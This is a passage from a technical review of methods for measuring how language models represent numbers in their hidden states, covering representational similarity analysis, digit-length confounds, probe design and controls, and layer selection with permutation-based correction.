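Mistral scored 50.0% on plain numerals, probably because of the prompt. The paper attributes the score to a missing link between representation and answer, but with the prompts from another of its experiments, Llama was right 97.6% of the time and Mistral 99.4%. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, then found that Mistral compared numerals with at least 99.9% accuracy once the answer order was balanced.

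The base version of Llama, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, is a clearer case. Its correlation with the logarithmic RDM was 0.95, slightly above the 0.94 of the instruction-tuned version, yet it scored 50% on the comparisons, so the geometry isn't sufficient for the behaviour. Cacioli also calls the geometry necessary, but every model tested had it, so the results can't show what a model without it would do. When Cacioli altered the hidden states directly, changes to the layers with the clearest geometry had little effect on the answers.

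### What else shapes a number RDM

Numbers that differ in size usually differ in spelling too. For 1, 2, 10 and 20, an RDM that records only whether two numbers have the same number of digits correlates with the logarithmic RDM at 0.85, which is higher than the linear RDM's correlation with it. A model that represented only the length of these numbers would therefore appear to have logarithmic geometry.

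With a wider range of numbers, researchers can separate the two explanations. In the 26-number study, logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation in the RDM and digit count for 8% to 15%, each after allowing for the other. In the second paper, Cacioli examined the boundaries in six models, using the numbers from 4 to 20 and from 70 to 130, and compared the plain logarithmic RDM with one that added a constant of 1 to every pair on opposite sides of a boundary. The constant makes 9 and 10 as far apart as two numbers on the same side when one is three times the other.

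The version with the boundary fitted better in all six models, at every layer in the main analysis. A boundary between 9 and 10 raised the correlation by 0.02 to 0.09 on average, and one between 99 and 100 raised it by 0.16 to 0.48. A false boundary at 15 did not raise it, and one at 150 raised it by 0.01 to 0.04. The distance between 9 and 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because Llama encodes 9 and 10 as one token each and still showed the effect.

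Cacioli attributes the boundary to how numbers are written, not to knowledge of categories. Only Gemma and Qwen could reliably sort numbers by digit count, but the boundary also appeared in the other models. The models showed no comparable jump at about 22°C, the boundary between cold and hot temperatures. That control is imperfect because the temperatures ran from −20 to 100, which introduced minus signs and changes in digit count elsewhere in the range.

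The extra distance was somewhat related to behaviour. In five of the six models, confidence was higher for pairs that crossed a boundary than for pairs with the same ratio that didn't. This mostly gets in the way of measuring precision, which is another reason to match the number of digits within each pair.

Similarity of digit strings matters even between numbers of equal length. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One depends only on the ratio of the two numbers and ranks pairs in the same order as logarithmic distance. The other is edit distance, the fewest digits one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. On average, the logarithmic measure explained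 61% of the variation in ratings, edit distance 21%, and the two together 73%.

Context changed the balance between edit distance and logarithmic distance but did not remove either. Edit distance alone explained 31% of the variation when the prompt presented the numbers as strings of characters and 16% when it presented them as integers. Information about both distances also appeared in the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The outputs of a probe trained to read logarithmic distance correlated with that distance at 0.92, but also with edit distance at 0.39.

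Marjieh and colleagues then tested whether this mixture leads to mistakes. For example, they asked which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, had a concentration closer to 785. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. The small Llama model chose wrongly 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% with five-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o was wrong 0.02% and 0.41% of the time.

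The similarity ratings would have predicted these errors badly. Edit distance explained about 36% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings but only 11% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, yet the Llama model made far more errors, at 11% and 19%. This isn't a direct test of RSA, because the ratings are answers to a prompt and not distances between hidden states, but it shows that a model can mix digits with quantity in one task and keep them apart in another.

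The sentence around a number can change the arrangement too. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers from 1 to 9 into sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic and other topics in four models. They compared the arrangements across topics using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between topics was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. They left out sentences about odd and even numbers and about primes because those had a different structure. In a mathematical version of Qwen, the direction that separated odd from even was almost at right angles to the direction for size. A carrier sentence such as "The set of odd numbers includes 3" could therefore add distances between neighbouring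 numbers that are unrelated to quantity.

### Why matching geometry can hide different behaviour

RSA compares how models arrange their average states and doesn't measure how precisely they represent them. In the apple example, the two models have the same average estimates, so RSA would give a perfect score despite their very different d′ values. A researcher can fill the RDM with held-out d′ values instead of raw distances, but the ranking step discards their overall size, so the d′ values themselves must also be reported to show precision.

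Even if two models' hidden states match fully in arrangement and precision, the rest of each network may use them differently. Both models could have the same hidden states for every number, but only one model's later layers might use the direction that encodes size. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about learning. Suppose two tasks use the same model and inputs but share no possible answers. The hidden states are identical, so RSA is 1, yet training on one task would change none of the output weights that training on the other would change. The proof covers only the output layer, and Sweeney does not claim that similarity scores are always uninformative.

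The RSA score between two networks can also change while the functions they compute stay the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, a simplified kind in which many different weight settings compute exactly the same function. As the weights drift among these settings, the score can fluctuate unpredictably. It reflects what the networks compute only when some further constraint forces them into a single pattern of similarities.

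Larger networks show such mismatches in practice. Besides RSA and Procrustes, these studies often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes the inner product of every pair of centred hidden states in each system, then measures how similar the two resulting tables are.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers that had been hardened against tiny, deliberately harmful changes to a picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, more hardening made the models' internal representations more alike but made their predictions agree less often. Among the most hardened models, two models' representations were more similar for images on which their predictions disagreed than for images on which they agreed, according to CKA, Procrustes and a measure of topology. The models shared more of each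 image's ten nearest neighbours when their predictions agreed, but the difference was less than one neighbour.

The disagreement seems to come from the final classification layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced that layer with a newly trained one, the models' predictions agreed more. They had measured similarity using the hidden states just before that layer, so their measurements could not have detected the problem.

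The most direct criticism of geometric comparisons is that they can miss differences in how individual units respond. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained twenty small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and another twenty with an added goal that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Both groups were about 98.5% accurate. RSA scores averaged 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.961 for the specialised ones, and the groups did not differ significantly on RSA, CKA or Procrustes. But the specialised networks had more sharply tuned units, and they classified 28.2% of heavily blurred images correctly, compared with 31.8% for the ordinary networks.

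None of the three scores detected this small difference in reliability. Bertram and colleagues also found that, in recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a random 5% of the neurons gave nearly the same RSA and CKA results as the whole population. They argue that the scores describe what someone could read from a population of units, and that researchers should measure separately how the units divide up the work.

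### The choice of stimuli and the choice of measure

Replacing RSA with another measure may not solve the problem, although some measures are clearly less useful than others. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several measures separated 35 vision models into families with the same design and type of training. RSA and CKA did best, with a d′ between families of 3.95 and 3.91. Measures that allowed any linear mapping from one model to another did worse, since such a flexible mapping can make quite different models look alike. The near tie between RSA and CKA isn't surprising, because versions of the two are mathematically equivalent with suitable centring.

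In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (October 2026), Khaous and Wisniewski compared the choice of measure with the choice of stimuli. They used vowels because phoneticians can determine how vowels should be arranged without consulting a model. Two resonances of the vocal tract, which ordinary signal processing can recover from a recording, give each vowel a position on a plane. They scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages by how well they matched this arrangement. The 27 included trained speech models, simple measurements of the sound spectrum and untrained networks.

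RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the rankings. Some of this agreement came from including untrained networks that scored far below the trained models. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, the correlations were 0.78 to 0.91, and in English alone one fell to 0.64.

The choice of vowels had a larger effect on the scores. Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew five of the 28 English vowel categories at random and measured how far the trained models beat the spectral measurements. The measured advantage differed by 0.146 on average between two draws, although the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Using more categories did not change the average advantage but made the rankings of the 27 representations more stable. Rankings from two random draws correlated at 0.54 with five categories, 0.93 with 14 and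 0.97 with 20.

The results apply to vowels, and most of the work on choosing categories used only English. Still, Cacioli's two papers contain a similar effect for numbers. Llama's correlation with the plain logarithmic RDM peaked at 0.96 for the 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 and at 0.92 for the numbers from 4 to 20, but only at 0.44 for those from 70 to 130. Mistral's peak fell from 0.89 for 4 to 20 to 0.14 for 70 to 130. The numbers from 70 to 130 differ by less than a factor of two, so size has little effect on the distances and the extra digit at 100 dominates. A study that compares models should therefore list its numbers, give every model the same ones, and check whether the ranking holds for a different set.

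## Choosing the probe

RSA compares distances without fitting anything, but reading a number out of hidden states requires fitting a probe, so the measured precision depends on the probe as well as the model. Suppose one probe estimates the number of apples from a model's hidden states with a standard deviation of 4, and a better probe estimates it from the same hidden states with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of telling 48 apples from 50 with a single estimate rises from 60% to 69%, although the model hasn't changed.

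The result depends on the probe's form, its training data, its capacity (how complicated a pattern it can learn) and the scale on which it predicts. Fitting usually minimises the squared error. If the probe predicts the number itself, a 1% error at 1,000 therefore counts 10,000 times as much as a 1% error at 10, and the weights will suit large numbers better than small ones. Predicting the logarithm instead makes the two errors count about equally.

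### When a perfect fit means nothing

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* fitted a linear probe to predict the logarithms of its 26 numbers from hidden states with 4,096 entries. The R² was 1.0 at every layer.

The probe would have fit almost any 26 labels perfectly, even random numbers in place of the logarithms. It has 4,096 weights and a constant, so fitting 26 values means solving 26 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which is practically always possible. Using all 130 hidden states instead of the 26 averages wouldn't help, because 130 is still far below 4,097. Infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well, and they would give different estimates for a 27th number.

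Because the fit was perfect at every layer, Cacioli could not use it to choose one. As a check, he used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most. He required positions along that direction to correlate with the logarithm of the number at more than 0.80. Because PCA doesn't use the labels, a correlation this high is evidence that the main variation follows size, or something correlated with size, such as digit count. But it doesn't show which of the infinitely many perfect probes is the right one, and Cacioli acknowledges that his direction is not unique.

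### Held-out numbers and regularisation

If the test sentences are new but contain the same numbers as the training sentences, the probe can succeed by memorising the label for each token, such as "48". Keeping some numbers out of the training data entirely prevents this, but it requires many more than 26 numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) used the whole numbers up to 2,000, with 1,800 for training and 200 for testing.

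Regularisation limits how freely the probe can fit its training data. Ridge regression, a common form, minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

so a larger λ forces the weights to be smaller. Researchers should choose λ on validation data, which they keep apart from both the training and the test data. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts from hidden states whether a model will succeed at a task, set aside 20% of the training data to choose the layer, the token and the regularisation, and then used the test data exactly once.

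The same λ can constrain a probe more on one model than on another. If a layer's outputs are ten times larger, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size, and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value.

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained linear probes on the internal activity of DINOv3, an image model, to locate people and animals in drawings. With a fixed regularization penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. The fixed penalty constrained the untrained copy's probes more because the copy's activity varied less. When the researchers used the data to choose the penalty, the untrained copy's R² rose to 0.66, and the ratio between the two models' scores fell from about 2.7 to about 1.4.

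### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

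| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is marginally more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it learns random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

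Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

For numbers, the equivalent control would assign each number, such as 48, a random value and keep that value in every sentence. This works only when the same numbers appear in training and testing. If the researcher holds out some numbers entirely from training, no probe can predict their random values, and the control score is at chance whatever the probe's capacity. A researcher with enough numbers to hold some out therefore needs this control less.

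A control for digit count would be more useful, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design that could be adapted. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The study therefore trained control probes, with the same penalty, on labels shuffled among states at the same position. At the layers it focused on, all 50 real probes beat these controls. To control for digit count, a researcher could shuffle the values among numbers of the same length. A probe that detects only length would do equally well on the real and the shuffled values.

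Control tasks are still a standard check, and the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as one, but they have had critics from early on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solver of a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be trivial and quite unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This penalises complicated probes, and the paper reports that it works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

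### Directions found with and without labels

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) reached different conclusions about number spacing depending on whether they used PCA or partial least squares (PLS) to reduce the hidden states to a single direction. They gave six models prompts that ended with a number and an equals sign, using groups of numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. PLS looks for the direction that varies most closely with the labels, in this case the numbers themselves.

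They then measured a scaling rate, β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows with each power of ten. β is 1 for logarithmic spacing and 10 for linear spacing, and a β below 1 means the spacing is more compressed than logarithmic.

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
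| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, the spacing is fairly close to logarithmic for all six models, and beyond logarithmic for three of them. PLS gives a higher β for every model. Mistral's spacing is almost exactly logarithmic with PCA but steeper than linear with PLS, though the PLS figure is very uncertain (standard deviation 8.28). AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because it preserves the original spacing, whereas PLS stretches it to match the labels.

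In Llama-3.1-8B, positions along the main PCA direction had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the numbers, so they were barely in order and their spacing means little. The PLS direction reached 0.93. PCA can also pick up string length. When Pythia received random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers, PCA gave a β of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.89, nearly the same as for real numbers (0.54 and 0.94). The two methods also used different layers in every model, so some of the difference between their results may come from the layer.

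*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* argues that much of the dispute over linear and logarithmic codes comes from differences in method. A smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short ranges, so a linear probe can recover values from it. Hidden states with thousands of dimensions can also easily contain some directions that track the number and others that track its logarithm. A probe that successfully predicts either one therefore doesn't rule out the other code.

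A probe can also succeed using a small part of what the hidden states contain. *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for uses such as search. Linear models recovered decimals between 0 and 1 with an R² of at least 0.95, but the first principal component held only 3% to 29% of the variance. It never held much more than 40% in the other tests, which included negative numbers. The paper describes the remaining variation as noise that obscures the number.

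That seems too strong where precision is concerned. Variation in other directions lowers d′ only if the probe can't separate it from the number. An R² of 0.95 is a better reason for doubt. If the decimals are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.065. An observer with one estimate of each value would put 0.48 and 0.50 in the right order only about 59% of the time. R² depends on the range of the test values as well as on the errors, so it can't replace a threshold.

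Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction backwards, to measure how much of the variance in the hidden states the labels explain. In DINOv3, the labels explained 18% of the variance in the trained model and 2% in the untrained copy, a much clearer gap than with ordinary probes. They think such measures matter because a probe can be accurate while the structure it ignores governs behaviour on out-of-distribution data. However, they did not test whether the backward measure predicts behavioural failures.

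### Digit codes and sine waves

The probes described so far look for a single quantity that grows with the number. Levy and Geva looked for separate digits instead. They spaced the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, so that 9 is next to 0, and trained a probe to predict the point for each digit of a number. On held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the earliest layers. The same method in other bases mostly scored below 20%. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers around one circle was right at most 1% of the time.

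This last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on their circle, while neighbouring numbers on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. An error of one degree would leave a digit correct but shift the whole number by five or six. A probe that is almost never exactly right could therefore still estimate size fairly well. Levy and Geva also accept that the models may hold several representations of a number at once.

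The choice of probe can greatly affect the measured precision. On the circle for units, 48 and 50 are two steps apart, and so are 948 and 950. A digit probe could therefore find the same precision for both pairs, but if the model follows Weber's law, a size probe would separate 948 from 950 much less well than 48 from 50. Llama's errors give some support to the digit account. When Levy and Geva asked it to compare numbers that differed in one digit, it was wrong for 6% of pairs that differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it were comparing approximate sizes, it should have made the fewest errors on pairs that differed in the hundreds.

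A study can miss such a code by not looking for it. Cacioli planned to test for repeating patterns only if linear, logarithmic and power-law curves all fitted badly. That never happened, so Cacioli never ran the test.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, designed a probe that can use repeating patterns and overall size together. It first computes a set of weighted sums *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on from the hidden state. Each sum has its own sine wave, with an amplitude *a*, a frequency *f* and a starting phase φ that the probe learns. The score for each candidate number *n* from 0 to 999 is

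score(*n*) = Σₖ *z*ₖ *a*ₖ sin(φₖ + *f*ₖ*n*),

and the probe chooses the number with the highest score. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers can identify the last digit, while a very long wave can follow size. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each number and learns nothing about numbers missing from its training data. The sine waves run through those numbers too, so this probe can identify them.

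The probe was tested on six models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families, using recipes, medical codes, dated documents and mathematical problems. The numbers in the test data did not appear in training. This probe and an earlier sinusoidal one exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two of the cases compared, and 90% in most. The weak results were mainly at the first and last layers. Linear and other probes from earlier work did worse. Because most scores were above 90%, exact accuracy leaves little room to rank models by precision.

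The training text mattered as much as the sine waves. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, probes trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts. Probes trained on the artificial prompts worked well on other prompts of that kind but not on natural text. Most of the number studies described so far used short template sentences, so their probes may not work well on natural text either.

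The sinusoidal probe also gave different results from TunedLens, an established tool that learns to translate each layer's hidden states into the model's eventual prediction for the next token. Large numbers take several tokens, and Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at the last token still contains the earlier pieces. Their probe recovered the piece just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell close to zero by the fifth piece back. TunedLens recovered pieces from at most two tokens back, and only about half the time. A researcher using only TunedLens would conclude that the model had lost most of the number. The comparison wasn't quite even, however, because only the sinusoidal probe was trained to recover numbers.

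The sinusoidal probe makes mistakes of its own. When Štefánik and colleagues applied it to days and months, every error was on the first item, Monday or January. When they reversed the lists, the errors moved to Sunday and December. The model's hidden states were the same, so the fault must lie with the probe, which apparently can't handle whichever item has the label zero. (They also used sinusoidal patterns to steer models away from arithmetic errors, which is evidence about what the models use.)

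### Directions fitted on different benchmarks

The label "48" is unambiguous, but researchers who want to measure a broader capability from hidden states, such as mathematical reasoning, have to define it with example texts. Their choice of examples can strongly affect the direction they find.

For *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted 337 public datasets under 94 capabilities. For 16 capabilities with at least six benchmarks each, they averaged the hidden states from one benchmark to get a direction, then tried to match it with the direction from another benchmark for the same capability. The right match ranked first among the 16 candidates only 20.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Pooling three benchmarks on each side raised this to 33.9%.

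Li and colleagues also trained probes to separate texts about a capability from other texts. When the training and test texts came from the same benchmarks, the probes were almost perfect, because they could detect each dataset's format. When they were tested on a benchmark left out of training, the best method averaged 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some of the mismatch must come from the data, since the corpus includes video file names and records with no readable text, and two benchmarks with the same label may test quite different things. Even so, a direction fitted on one benchmark is a poor measure of a general capability. Researchers who fit a direction to avoid relying on benchmark scores may still depend on the benchmark through the training data.

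### Comparing models fairly

A researcher comparing two models can use the same probe settings for both, but those settings may suit one model better, as the fixed penalty suited the trained version of DINOv3. If she instead tunes the probe to each model, the result partly reflects how much tuning she does. Suppose the scores from different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 5 settings will be about 2.3 points above average, and the best of 50 about 4.5, so a model tested with 50 settings gains around 2 points over one tested with 5 without being any more precise.

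*RepBench* shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the method. Li and colleagues used four methods to read the capabilities from 12 models. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model came first with principal component analysis (PCA), second with the difference between average hidden states, third with logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), and last with J-Lens, which reads hidden states through words that describe the capability. The differences among the top models were small.

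The best protection is to use several families of probe, such as a linear probe for size, a digit probe and a sinusoidal probe, and to publish the ranking of models from each. Every model should get the same number of settings to try, the same training sentences and the same rule for choosing among the results. This stops the researcher from favouring a model by accident, though the comparison still isn't perfectly fair, because one family may need less tuning for some models than for others.

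Štefánik and colleagues treat their probe's accuracy as a lower bound, because a better probe might recover more. This is a sensible way to report precision, as long as accuracy is measured on held-out data. More flexible probes are not always better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, neural probes lost more accuracy than linear ones when predicting success rates for models that reasoned at length.

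Lower bounds are less helpful for ranking models. If the best probes give a d′ of 2 for model A and 1.5 for model B, then, apart from sampling error, each model has at least that much precision. Model B could still be more precise if it encodes the information in a form that none of the probes can decode. The evidence that A is more precise is stronger if A scores higher with every family of probe and the gap stays about the same as the search for better probes continues.

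## Choosing the layer

Researchers usually fit a separate probe to each layer, so a language model with 32 layers gives 32 precision figures, which can differ widely. A researcher who looks at all of them and reports the most striking one can easily find a link between precision and reliability that is due to chance.

### Why precision changes with depth

Early layers can't hold a quantity that the model hasn't worked out yet. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model addition problems with three-digit numbers and examined its hidden states just before it answered. At layer 15, the hidden states for answers with different hundreds digits were not clearly separated. At layer 25, they formed clearer clusters, arranged roughly in a circle.

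A model can need several layers to work out the size of a number, even one printed in the prompt. For 5.7 × 10², it has to combine the 5.7 with the exponent, which are in different tokens. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, probed seven models on such numbers and could read the numbers' sizes accurately only after several layers. When the prompt asked which of two numbers was larger, the answer became readable in even later layers.

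Precision can also fall with depth, because each layer adds other information to the hidden state. Suppose the average states for 48 and 50 are 2 units apart at both layer 10 and layer 20, but information about the rest of the sentence raises the standard deviation along the line between them from 0.5 at layer 10 to 2 at layer 20. Then d′ drops from 4 to 1.

Štefánik and colleagues got most of their weak results at the first and last layers. They suggest this is because those layers spread a number across most of their features, which also carry information about the surrounding language, whereas the middle layers encode the whole number in a small set of features. The encoding hardly changed across the layers in between. In a small Llama model, a probe trained on one layer worked well on most of the others. Probes trained on all layers but one also read numbers from the held-out layer with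 close to 100% accuracy, as long as it wasn't at either end.

Štefánik and colleagues found a nearly flat profile, while Yuchi and colleagues found a gradual rise. The two studies used different probes and different kinds of numbers, so their profiles may not be directly comparable.

### How profiles differ between models

In *LAYERSCOPE*, Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used the hidden states from each layer of seven video-processing models to classify clips or sort them into groups. Qwen3-VL did best at its last layer, while two PE-AV models did best at the first of their four video layers on one set of clips. When Gemma 4 sorted those clips into groups, layer 13 scored 0.168 higher than the last layer on a scale from 0 to 1. Six of the seven models had an intermediate layer that beat the last one on at least one task. These tasks don't measure number precision, but the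 results are a reason not to assume that one depth suits every model.

The choice of layer can also determine whether a researcher finds any difference between models. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) probed models that accept images for the number of objects in a picture. Stronger and weaker models both represented number well by the end of the vision encoder, the part that processes the picture. In the later language layers, the stronger models kept this information while the weaker ones rapidly lost it. A researcher who measured only the vision encoder would therefore judge the models about equally precise and miss the large difference near the output.

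### The usual rules

The simplest rule is to use the last layer, which leaves the researcher no choice to make. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues found that, over 21 combinations of model and task, the last layer scored 2.49 percentage points below the best layer on average. They also tried choosing layers by geometry, without looking at task results. The best geometric measure was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the hidden states spread over. It reduced the average gap to 1.43 points, but it did worse than the last layer in 4 of the 21 cases. With another geometric measure, the gap was 4.47 points when they chose the layer with the lowest value and 9.97 when they chose the layer with the highest.

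Using the same layer number for every model works only when the models have similar depths. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish language models with 32, 40, 50 and 60 layers. Layer 16 is halfway through the shallowest model and about a quarter of the way through the deepest.

Fixed relative depth avoids this problem. For example, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) read numbers of up to six digits from the middle layer of each model. The probes could recover a number's last digit almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7. Since the probes were applied only to the middle layer, the remainder might still be readable from another layer.

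Researchers can also average over a band of neighbouring layers, which reduces noise and makes the result less sensitive to the exact choice. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) used cross-validation to choose several layers for detecting false statements made by language models. Using three, five or seven layers changed the score by at most 0.002. The best layers formed one continuous band, but ranking layers by Cohen's *d*, which is calculated much like d′, picked out scattered ones. Every fixed rule tested did worse than cross-validation.

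The most popular rule is to use the best layer. This is reasonable for finding out how much a model represents, provided that the researcher chooses the layer on validation data and measures precision on other data. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, in models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on the test data inflated the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output only because of this inflation. In 11 others the advantage was real, but the largest one also appeared in an untrained copy of the model, so it came from the model's design rather than its training.

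### The chance of a false result

Choosing a layer because it predicts reliability is riskier than choosing it because it represents numbers well. Suppose a researcher measures the precision of seven models at 32 layers and, at each layer, correlates precision with reliability. Suppose also that the two are in fact unrelated. With a significance level of 0.05, each test has a 5% chance of a false result. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one would be

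1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81, or 81%.

With only seven models, choosing the strongest layer would also tend to produce a false result that looks significant. A correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant, and the strongest of 32 layers unrelated to capability would typically reach about 0.83, positive or negative.

Real layers aren't independent, because each one only revises the hidden states from the layer before. If 32 layers behave like five independent ones, the chance of a false result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is much lower than the 81% for 32 independent layers, but still more than four times the intended 5%. The strongest correlation would typically be about 0.63.

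Because neighbouring layers are similar, a result that appears at several layers in a row has not been independently confirmed at each one. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, tested this on artificial data with 65 processing stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. When the noise in neighbouring stages was strongly correlated, a rule that required three consecutive stages above the threshold placed the start at stage 1, while a rule that required five gave the right answer. They then shuffled the labels for a real model of protein structure, so that there was nothing to find. The three-stage rule still found a signal in 12% to 17% of cases and the five-stage rule in 4% to 7%, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

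### Repeating the choice inside every permutation

Dividing the significance level by 32 would control false positives, but with seven models a correlation would then have to reach about 0.94 to be significant. A permutation test that repeats the search over layers is usually less strict and doesn't require estimating how many layers are effectively independent.

1. Correlate precision with reliability at every layer and keep the strongest correlation, ignoring its sign.
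2. Shuffle the reliability scores among the models. Using the same shuffle at every layer, recalculate all the correlations and again keep the strongest.
3. Repeat the second step many times. Seven models have only 5,040 possible orders, so a computer can try them all.
4. Count how often the strongest correlation is at least as high as the real one. That share, with the true order included in the count, is the p-value.

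The search inflates the shuffled results as much as the real one, so the comparison is fair. Using one shuffle for all layers also preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If the real maximum is 0.80, an ordinary test at that layer gives a p-value of about 0.03. The corrected p-value would be about 0.63 if the 32 layers were independent and 0.15 if they behaved like five independent layers. Any other choice made after seeing the results, such as the token or type of probe, has to be repeated for each shuffle too.

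*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this correction to similarity scores between models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which means 1,024 comparisons for two 32-layer models. On random data, the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers. Repeating the search for the highest score in every shuffle corrected for this rise, but correcting each pair of layers separately did not.

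They then re-examined evidence that more capable language models are more similar to vision models. After the correction, the correlation between capability and linear CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correction also removes an effect of the width of the hidden states, which accounts for part of this fall. Scores based on which items are nearest neighbours still correlated with capability at about 0.85.

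A strong result survives the correction. Brzezinka tested whether a model's internal activity distinguishes 42 famous names from 42 invented ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When he reselected the best layer in every shuffle, the cutoff for the top 5% of shuffles ranged from 0.70 to 0.74. For one layer chosen in advance, the cutoff is about 0.62 by a standard formula. The real scores were 0.95 to 1.00, far above both cutoffs. Telling correct answers about famous athletes from false ones was harder. One probe scored below the level expected by chance, and Brzezinka calls even the best score, 0.93, suggestive rather than established.

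Shuffling must also account for groups in the data. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents people's demographic identity, searched 32 layers with 240 test items. The items came from only 12 related pairs of categories, so they amounted to far fewer than 240 independent observations. According to the study, the analysis would have identified the wrong layer three times without corrections for the search and the grouping.

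### Number probes and spoken answers in seven models

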